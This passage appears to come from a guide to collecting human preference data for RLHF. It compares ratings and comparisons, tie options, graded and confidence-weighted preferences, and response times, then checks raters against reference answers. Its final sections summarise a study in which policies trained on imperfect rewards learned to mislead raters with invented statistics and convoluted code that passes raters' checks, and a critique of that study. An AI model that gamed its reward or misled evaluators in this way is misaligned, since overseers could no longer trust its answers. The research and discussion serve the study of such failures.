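Ratings and comparisons contradict each other when they produce opposite winners, but hardly do when one gives a tie and the other a narrow win. Both formats produced a winner on 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about 34% of those cases. If the two formats' results were unrelated, the winners would differ in about 50% of those cases.

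But raters also disagree with each other when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth rater's comparisons against the combined verdict of the other three, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1%, so switching formats changed the verdict about as much as switching raters did. (Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would score about 56%, so none of this agreement is impressive.)

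The format probably had some effect. Three raters' combined verdict is steadier than one rater's, so two combined verdicts should have agreed more than 62.7% of the time if ordinary disagreement were the only cause. But nobody judged in both formats, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the mismatch came from the format and how much from having different raters.

A further experiment by Bansal and colleagues has the same problem. Raters scored two answers side by side on the same seven-point scale, and the results differed from the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Seeing the other answer may have changed the scores, as it did for Hsee's dictionaries, or a new set of separate ratings might have differed just as much from the old ones.

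GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs of answers using both ratings and comparisons. Using a single judge removes differences between raters, but its ratings and comparisons still disagreed on 38% of the pairs where both produced a winner. GPT-3.5 was a poor judge, though, since it changed its choice on 47% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

The raters' written reasons fit the idea that raters check a single answer against the request, but check two answers against each other. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling", included two people and followed many other rules. One answer was short and followed some of the rules, while the other was a rambling story about an orange that broke most of them. Raters who scored the answers separately went through the rules and gave the short answer a 4 and the story a 2. Of the three raters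 who compared the answers, two preferred the story, and one of these called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". Different people gave the scores and the choices, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Policies do better in the format that trained them

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few from people. They generated 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions and used each reward model to select the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over picking an Alpaca answer at random.

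| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good when people judge by comparisons, but no better when they judge by ratings. With 553 instructions, the 5.9-point gap in the top row is barely large enough to distinguish from chance, and the 0.7-point gap in the bottom row is far too small.

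The pattern reappeared when Bansal and colleagues used a different kind of reward model and had GPT-3.5 do the judging. It held even after they converted the ratings into comparisons, so that both reward models had the same training objective. The comparison-trained model then led by 2.3 points under comparisons and trailed by 4 points under ratings. So the pattern seems to come from the judgements themselves, not from the way the reward model learns from them. A developer who collects comparisons and then measures progress only by comparisons may overestimate it, and it costs little to have people rate a sample of the new policy's answers as well.

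### When the same raters do both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the HelpSteer2 raters score two answers and then choose between them, with no option to call them equally good. This time the ratings and comparisons agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in scores and the strength of the preference. When two answers had the same score on the five-point scale, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

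These raters chose just after writing down their scores, and few people like to contradict themselves so soon. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Their data probably understate the effect of the format, while those from Bansal and colleagues overstate it by mixing it with differences between people.

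Reward models performed similarly whether they were trained on ratings or comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 items, the best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0. A model trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5, and one that also used the strength of each preference scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons afterwards gave 93.7. Gaps of less than a point could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that combining the formats helps.

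Reward models trained on ratings and those trained on comparisons have different uses. A model trained on ratings gives scores that stay close to the raters' scale, so a developer can discard every answer below "mostly helpful". Wang and colleagues finished training their best model on comparisons, and its scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65, with no fixed point at which an answer counts as good.

In *PrivacyAlign*, too, the same people labelled each draft and stated a preference. Two raters agreed on 78.1% of preferences and 78.4% of the labels for leaks, with kappas of 0.606 and 0.558. A yes-or-no question with a clear meaning was thus about as reliable as a comparison. The labels for omissions were much less reliable. Raters agreed on 75.8% of them, but they marked only 16.5% of the drafts as leaving something out, so they would have agreed on 72% by chance alone. The comparisons had some advantage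 because Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs in which at least two of three AI judges picked the same draft as better. Raters could also revise their judgements after reading an AI-written summary of the differences.

### Irrelevant features and AI judges

If raters look for differences when they compare, they may give too much weight to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on AI judges. They took the answer a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the content. This reversed about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

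A judge that gave every answer the same score would look just as robust on both tests, so it matters that Tripathi and colleagues also made some answers worse by breaking one to three formatting instructions. At first, both formats usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while separate scores stayed about as accurate.

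*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers that are close in quality. When two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers out of 10, the scores within a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, but often picked a different one when asked again. Rankings of several answers can also depend on which answers are included. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of three answers, AI judges reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases.

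People may not behave like these judges. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. But Alpaca's answers were all fairly short, so a length bias would have been hard to detect.

### Shorter scales and merged votes

Collecting ratings also involves choosing the length of the scale and how to handle several ratings of one answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied both choices. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each read five answers to prompts about gender. They rated every answer on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality,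 across 1,761 answers.

Raters scored the same answer differently in about 85% of cases. When a rater called an answer emotionally aware, the same rater also called it toxic 20.8% of the time. A single overall comparison would hide these mixed opinions.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among White participants. These gaps could reflect different views of the answers or different thresholds for agreeing with a statement, and five answers per person are too few to measure anyone's threshold. However, Black participants did not rate helpfulness significantly higher, so general leniency is unlikely to explain their higher ratings for emotional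 awareness.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

| Version of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
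|---|---|
| Five points, every rating | −0.242 |
| Three points, every rating | −0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five points, average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Five points, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points, one rater picked at random | −0.146 |
| Five points, unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

They estimate that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point scale, and that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than taking a majority vote. They conclude that finer scales help and that disagreement among raters is informative.

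The shorter scales probably left fewer training pairs, which is a serious problem for both conclusions, though the paper doesn't give the numbers. Everyone in the study rated answers on a five-point scale. Ali and colleagues made the three-point and two-point versions by merging those ratings, and dropped the neutral ones for the two-point version. Direct preference optimisation needs pairs in which one answer is rated higher than the other, so an answer rated "agree" and one rated "strongly agree" no longer form a usable pair once those labels are merged.

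The version with one random rater per answer suggests how much the size of the training set could matter. It used the same kind of ratings on the same scale, but only about a third as many, and its effect was 40% smaller. The two-point version's effect was only 18% smaller, so a smaller training set could explain the whole difference. The unanimous version must have been tiny. If raters agreed on about 15% of the answers, it had around 260 of them, so its weak result is little evidence about whether consensus is a good filter.

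The number of labels can't explain why averaging did better than majority voting, because both versions have one label for each of the 1,761 answers. With about three raters per answer and five possible scores, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues then picked among the tied labels at random. This probably explains why their majority vote did about as well as picking one rater. Averaging uses all the scores. It also did nearly as well as keeping every rating separately, so the results support averaging over voting more clearly than they support preserving disagreement. A larger fall in toxicity shows that training changed the models more, but it doesn't show that they represent all the raters better.

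The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the source of the ratings. When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for a reinforcement learning method. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046.

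Ali and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of machine translation by Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler. Reward models in that study learned more from five-point ratings than from comparisons, although raters agreed about equally well in both formats. Together with the theory of thresholds, this is a fair reason to collect ratings on five or seven points instead of two, especially since developers can merge points later but can't recover distinctions that raters never recorded.

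### Which format for which ambiguity

The evidence supports asking raters for a rating or a yes-or-no judgment when the instructions can define the boundary between labels. Comparisons are better when raters can tell which answer they prefer but can't say how good either one is.

If the request is unclear, neither ratings nor comparisons help much until the developer clarifies it. With the PostgreSQL prompt, for example, comparisons mostly reflect how many raters assumed each meaning. If the prompt has to stay as it is, raters can score how good each answer is under the interpretation it is based on, and the developer can have them compare only answers based on the same interpretation.

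When people disagree about a standard, the right format depends on what they disagree about. For a policy on privacy or refusals, the developer can write down the rule and ask about each quality separately, as Tamber and colleagues did with leaks. For a poem, no instruction will make two people agree on what a 4 means, so comparisons are better, with several raters on each pair and every vote kept. If the developer wants to know whether groups of people differ, ratings can work too, but each person should score a few dozen answers, including some that everyone scores, so that differences in leniency aren't mistaken for differences in values.

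When answers are hard to check, raters should first score the parts they can verify, one answer at a time. If they start with a comparison, they may choose the answer that sounds more confident, at least if people resemble the AI judges in this respect. Comparing the answers afterwards can still help them catch omissions. Wang and colleagues used a similar order, but their raters saw both answers from the start.

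A developer who is still unsure can test both formats in the pilot. The same raters judge a few hundred pairs in one format and, some days later, in the other. They also judge some of the pairs again in the original format, which shows how often their verdicts change even when the format stays the same. The experiments with human raters described here lack this control. If switching formats changes verdicts no more often than repeating the question does, the developer can pick the cheaper format.

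## Recording ties, strength of preference and confidence

A developer who chooses comparisons still has to decide what raters can enter when neither answer seems better. In one pair from Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset has no ties, and the rater picked the first answer. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) report in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that ten reward models trained on this dataset scored the two answers almost identically, with an average gap of 0.0027.

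When annotators must pick a winner and can only guess, standard training treats their choice like one between a right answer and a wrong one. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two reward scores grows, so training on each such pair raises the chosen answer's score further above the other's. In datasets with only one judgement per pair, there is no opposite guess to offset this.

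*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how near-ties affect direct preference optimisation (DPO) in machine translation. For each sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a near-tie, with the marginally higher one labelled the winner. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs made DPO produce worse translations at nearly every distance from the starting policy. Leaving them out avoided this, but the resulting policies strongly favoured one translation in almost every new near-tie.

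### A tie option

The statistician Roger Davidson added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in 1970:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives back the Bradley–Terry model. With $\nu = 1$ and equal rewards, the three terms in the denominator are equal, so a win, a tie and a loss each have a probability of one third. For a gap of 2, take rewards of 1 and −1. The terms are then 2.72, 0.37 and 1, which gives A a 67% chance of winning, a 24% chance of a tie and a 9% chance of losing. (Chen and colleagues write $2\nu$ where this formula has $\nu$, so equal answers tie half the time when their parameter is 1.)

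If there is no tie button and everyone who would have pressed it picks at random, A wins 79% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of 1.3 instead of 2. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove a similar result for an older model by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, in which raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. In that model, if equal answers again tie a third of the time, a gap of 2 shrinks only to 1.83. The size of the error therefore depends a good deal on how raters decide what counts as a tie. The answers keep their order either way, but smaller gaps have less influence against the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

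When Chen and colleagues labelled their near-ties as ties and trained with either formula, the policies performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, drifted less and were better at recognising ties. On new pairs, half of them near-ties, the Rao–Kupper version sorted 73% correctly into ties and wins, compared with 60% after ordinary training on clear pairs. It recognised 72% of the near-ties, compared with 33%.

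However, these ties were chosen by an automatic metric or, in the experiments by Liu, Ge and Zhu, by language models, and ties chosen by people may be messier. Like any comparison, a tie doesn't show whether the answers are good or bad, so a developer may want to record quality as well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to comparisons when training a reward model that predicts a spread of scores. The labels give the scores a fixed meaning but hardly affected accuracy, changing average benchmark results by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes.

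A tie option can also make raters seem to agree more than they do. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house raters and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could answer "same". The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. If the group calling a tie had guessed instead, the share of opposite winners would have risen to about 17%, before counting the pairs that both groups called ties.

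The main objection to a tie button is that it lets raters avoid work. Someone paid by the pair can press it without reading either answer. A warning such as "Use Sparingly" on Bansal and colleagues' form may reduce this, but it also pushes honest raters back towards guessing. It is better to mix in some pairs with a known winner. A rater who calls ties on 30% of those pairs, when others do so on 5%, probably isn't reading the answers.

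### Degrees of preference

Developers often ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is, but they don't always use the replies. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded the others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements, 291 of 821.

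Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train on every grade. They treat the grades as intervals on a line of reward gaps, separated by cutoffs that the reward model learns along with the rewards. If $z$ is the rater's grade, counting up from "B much better", and $\zeta_k$ is the cutoff just above grade $k$, then

$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - (r_A - r_B))$$

The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. Suppose there are five grades with cutoffs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the gap is 1. The chance of any grade below "A much better" is $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%, and the chance of "about the same" or lower is $\sigma(0.5-1)$, or 38%. The chance of "A slightly better" is therefore 73% − 38%, or 35%.

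| Grade | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| A slightly better | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| About the same | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| B slightly better | 26% | 13% | 2% |
| B much better | 12% | 5% | 1% |

Training maximises the probability of the grades that raters chose. With three grades (win, tie and loss), the model is the Rao–Kupper model. Afsharrad and colleagues also have to keep the rewards and cutoffs from growing too large. If the reward model can fit every grade in the training data, the training loss keeps falling as both grow without limit.

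Other developers have adjusted the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by hand. The Llama 2 team tried subtracting a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin was 3 for "significantly better" and fell in steps to 0 for "negligibly better". At a reward gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training pushes the rewards of strongly graded pairs much further apart. HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which gives strong preferences more weight. However, training on a slight preference still widens the reward gap between the two answers without limit.

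Soft labels limit the reward gap that training favours between two answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues count "slightly better" as a 75% chance that the answer is better, and a tie as 50%. The loss is then lowest at a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, for a slight preference and at 0 for a tie. They would tell raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this answer. This makes the grade precise, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and on a contested question they may have little idea what others think. The method relies on their errors averaging out, as they did in the 787 guesses of an ox's weight that Francis Galton reported in 1907, whose average was within a pound of the truth.

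In their experiments, reward models learned more from finer grades than from plain choices, and including some ties also helped. One of the formats gave the exact probability that each answer was better, which no human rater could supply, so the labels must have been simulated. Afsharrad and colleagues report that learned cutoffs match or beat hand-picked numbers, and that their reward models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. A model that always guessed a middle grade could also do fairly well on that measure.

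The evidence from human grades is weaker. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used the clear and slight preferences in the MultiPref data. It ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. Averaged over 30 runs, the stated grades raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement among the four raters of each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

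Stated grades may still be useful despite these results. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked them only within each rater's own judgements, since one person's "slight" may be another's "clear". Slight preferences were more common, so a third of the comparisons could not be matched with one of a different grade and contributed only their winner. The agreement score also used the grades, counting a clear preference as 1, a slight one as a half and a tie as 0. Reward models trained with this score needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training, but each pair took four judgements, so the total number of judgements was 2.8 times as high.

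### Stated confidence

Strength of preference is different from confidence. A rater may be certain that one poem is slightly better than another, but unsure about a legal answer that is far better than the alternative if the case it cites exists and worthless if it doesn't. A scale from "slightly" to "significantly" better mixes the two, so the form needs a separate question about confidence, such as how likely a careful expert is to choose the same answer.

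A developer can weight each rater's choices in the training loss by how confident that rater was in them. This works even if some raters say "90%" more readily than others, because the weights only compare choices made by the same person. But each rater must be right more often when they feel sure. Weighting between raters gives some people more influence than others, so it also requires a given confidence level to mean the same thing for every rater. This holds if the raters are calibrated, meaning, for example, that they are right on about 80% of the choices they call 80% certain.

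Suppose one rater is 90% confident that answer A is better, and two others are each 60% confident in answer B. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the best way to combine their judgements is to multiply the odds. The first rater gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two each give 1.5 to 1 for B. The combined odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 for A, so A has an 80% chance of being better. But if the first rater is right only 60% of the time when reporting 90% confidence, A's chance is 40%, and a majority vote would have picked the answer more likely to be better.

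To prevent this, a developer can test each rater on pairs with a known winner, and replace a claimed 90% confidence with the rate at which that rater is right when claiming it. The test pairs have to be as hard as the real ones, because someone may be well calibrated on capital cities and badly overconfident about medical advice. Matters of taste have no right answer, so a developer can only test whether raters are more likely to repeat a confident choice than a less confident one when they see the pair again.

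The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats both kinds of weighting as open questions in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. It notes that weighting by confidence makes combined estimates more precise, but asks whether this also improves the training of AI systems. It also asks whether developers should pool confidence-weighted judgements from several raters, let raters discuss a pair before judging it, or give them more time to reflect and collect fewer judgements. AISI assumes throughout that the responses being judged have a true quality that someone could in principle establish, which suits code or medical advice better than poems.

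The higher agreement among raters who all felt certain in *PADMÉ* is encouraging, though they may have been certain of the same mistake.

Other results that seem to support confidence weighting come from AI raters. Besides selecting the small model's most confident labels, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* tested keeping all of them and weighting each pair by

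$$2\,(\sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the small model's score. A pair that this model considered 75% likely to go one way had a weight of 0.5, and a pair with equal scores had a weight of 0. With human labels for only 20% of the data, a larger model trained this way did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. But no rater stated any confidence, and another reward model judged the results. The experiment is evidence about AI raters only. A person's "90% sure" could be much more or much less informative than a gap between two scores.

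### Raters who cannot judge

Forms often don't let raters say that they can't evaluate the answers. In the data format that Afsharrad and colleagues describe, raters give the middle grade both when they find two answers about equal and when they are unsure which is better. If one of two mathematical proofs contains an error that the rater can't find, recording a tie teaches the reward model to score a valid proof and an invalid one the same. A "cannot judge" reply, unlike a tie, should contribute nothing to the loss, and the developer can send the pair to someone with more expertise.

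Abstentions can also make the remaining votes misleading. Suppose ten people compare the two proofs. Six realise they can't check them and abstain, and the other four prefer the invalid proof because it is better written. A developer who sees only the recorded vote of 4–0 will think the case is clear, so the dataset should show the number of abstentions alongside the votes.

Discarding every pair with an abstention removes mostly hard pairs, so the reward model gets the least training on the kinds of answers that people find hardest to check. Like a tie button, a "cannot judge" option also lets raters avoid the work of comparing answers. Paying less for abstentions would discourage this misuse, but it would also reward honest raters for guessing.

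### Response time

Response time seems to offer a measure of doubt without another question. Psychologists often describe choice with a drift-diffusion model. As a person compares two options, evidence wanders randomly up and down while drifting towards the better one, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary on either side. If the options are nearly equal the drift is weak, so reaching a boundary usually takes longer. With a reward gap $r$ and boundaries at $a$ and $-a$, the model gives

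$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

where $T$ is the time spent deciding, which averages $a^2$ when the gap is zero. The choice probability is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit for rewards. A more cautious person has a higher $a$, and decides more slowly but more consistently. With $a = 1$, the predictions are:

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
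|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 2 to 4, people choose the better answer almost every time, so their choices reveal little about its size, but their decision time halves. As it grows from 0 to 0.5, their choices change a lot but their decision time barely changes. Timing therefore helps least with close pairs, where a developer most wants to detect doubt. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found, in theory and simulation, that timing improved estimates of strong preferences but added little for weak ones. They then fitted the model to each person in three datasets of real choices. In simulations based on these fits, using response times made it easier to find the option each person liked best.

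Estimating how long a choice should take is hard, and errors in that estimate can distort the rewards. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by using a loss in which small errors in the estimated times largely cancel out. A developer first estimates the rewards from choices alone, then estimates the expected times, and finally fits the rewards again using both. This method did better than using choices alone on synthetic data and on preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of choices cannot always adapt to new kinds of raters, but that it can if it is also given their response times.

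All of this assumes that the developer can isolate the time spent deciding. People also differ in speed, and ignoring this can make a reward model less accurate than if it had not used response times at all. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated raters who followed the drift-diffusion model but worked at different speeds. A reward model predicted 76.3% of choices correctly when it learned from choices alone, 77.7% when it also learned from response times compared within each rater, and 69.9% when it compared times across all raters.

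On the real MultiPref data, response time didn't help, even though Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within each rater and among texts of similar length. The test wasn't clean, because the recorded times also included the time raters spent on other ratings and written justifications. But most judgements of long answers have a similar problem, because raters spend most of the time reading. Sawarni and colleagues themselves note that the time needed to take in a question may vary with the text.

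Text length can also create a false link between slow judgements and doubt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts, including rare words, hedging and negation, as predictors of disagreement among human coders. Only length was significant, with longer texts associated with more disagreement. Longer texts also take longer to read, so slow judgements would tend to be disputed ones even if hesitation were unrelated to disagreement.

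How raters spend the extra time also matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was associated with more agreement between raters, while longer, looping paths through the text were associated with less. Total response time combines these behaviours, so it can't distinguish them. Fast choices are ambiguous too because, as AISI notes, the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard. A rater who sees no hope of checking a proof may sensibly give up after a few seconds, and that quick choice would look like a strong preference in the timing data.

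Asking raters about their doubts makes more sense when the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. Two questions, one about strength of preference and one about confidence, should add less time than that, and raters would answer them while the text was still fresh in their minds.

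## Judging answers that are hard to check

Some tasks have a right answer that raters can't easily see. A program may fail on some valid inputs, or a case cited in a legal memo may not support the point, but a rater with ten minutes may have to go by how the answer looks. Neither the rater's stated confidence nor agreement with other raters shows whether the rater judged correctly. To find out, a developer has to know whether some of the answers are correct.

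### Scoring raters against reference answers

The usual way to check raters is to mix in items that have a reference answer from a slower, more reliable source, such as a full test suite for a program or several experts working without a time limit. These items should come from the same prompts and policy as the rest, so that raters can't pick them out.

Suppose a rater judges 200 such answers, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong, and approves 135 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The rater's accuracy is (135 + 30)/200, or 82.5%, but approving everything unread would score 75%. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, is more informative for the developer. Here it is 20/50, or 40%, compared with 100% for someone who approves everything.

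If raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a reward model can learn about correctness from the gap between those rates. If the rates were equal, the labels would contain no information about which answers are right, even if most of the labels were true.

The estimate of the false positive rate is rough: with 50 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%. A strong policy may not make 50 mistakes. If only 10 of the 200 answers were wrong and the rater approved 4 of them, the interval would run from 12% to 74%. A developer can add wrong answers on purpose, but raters who often see errors may look harder for them than they do in ordinary work. AISI points out that people auditing AI systems struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

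Reference answers can be wrong too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts rechecked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong. In Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), the model also exposed errors in the human solutions.

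Such errors distort raters' measured false positive rates most when the policy is good. If 190 of the 200 answers are right but the reference marks 5 of those as wrong, the developer's records show 15 wrong answers. A rater who makes no mistakes approves 5 of those 15, and so appears to have a false positive rate of 33%. It makes sense to have an expert recheck every item where good raters contradict the reference before anyone loses pay or work over it.

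### What happened to raters' accuracy after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how accurately raters judged a policy's answers before and after RLHF. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now long out of date.

In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The reference answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the second task, the policy wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write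 tests and run the code. The reference was a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues used three reward signals. For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the students in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the test-based verdicts and the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the students themselves.

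After training, the policies were hardly more accurate, but the share of their answers that raters approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, in the order of the table.

| Task and reward signal | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
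| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the top row, raters did worse than chance after the policy was trained. They don't seem to have put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The false positive rates can also be compared directly, because they cover only problems that both versions of the policy got wrong.

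Training changed the wrong answers. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended one option throughout and sometimes cited invented statistics. Wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the reference tests but failed the student's first test.

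As a check, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the reference answers. Those policies became more accurate, and their false positives rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward signals were responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up questioning it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong and later published as a conference blog post, they report that the training code cut off most of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was too short to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models were given none of the passage. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones,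 so the policy could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, hard-to-read code.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained in one of the three settings, which used Chatbot Arena votes. This time they supplied the full passages, used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut off the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the older model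 or its prompts.

Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

The objection seems right about the main claim, because an ordinary developer would let the policy read the passage. But the raters' mistakes were real, and they show how people respond to wrong answers that training has made persuasive. In some hard tasks, as in the flawed setup, the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although nobody has checked how much of that result would hold with longer prompts.

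Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the remaining mistakes are easy to spot. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 72% while the false positive rate still climbed from 47% to 70%. The share of all answers that are wrong and approved would fall from about 23% to 20%. Users would meet slightly fewer undetected errors, but a rater would be less likely to catch any given error.

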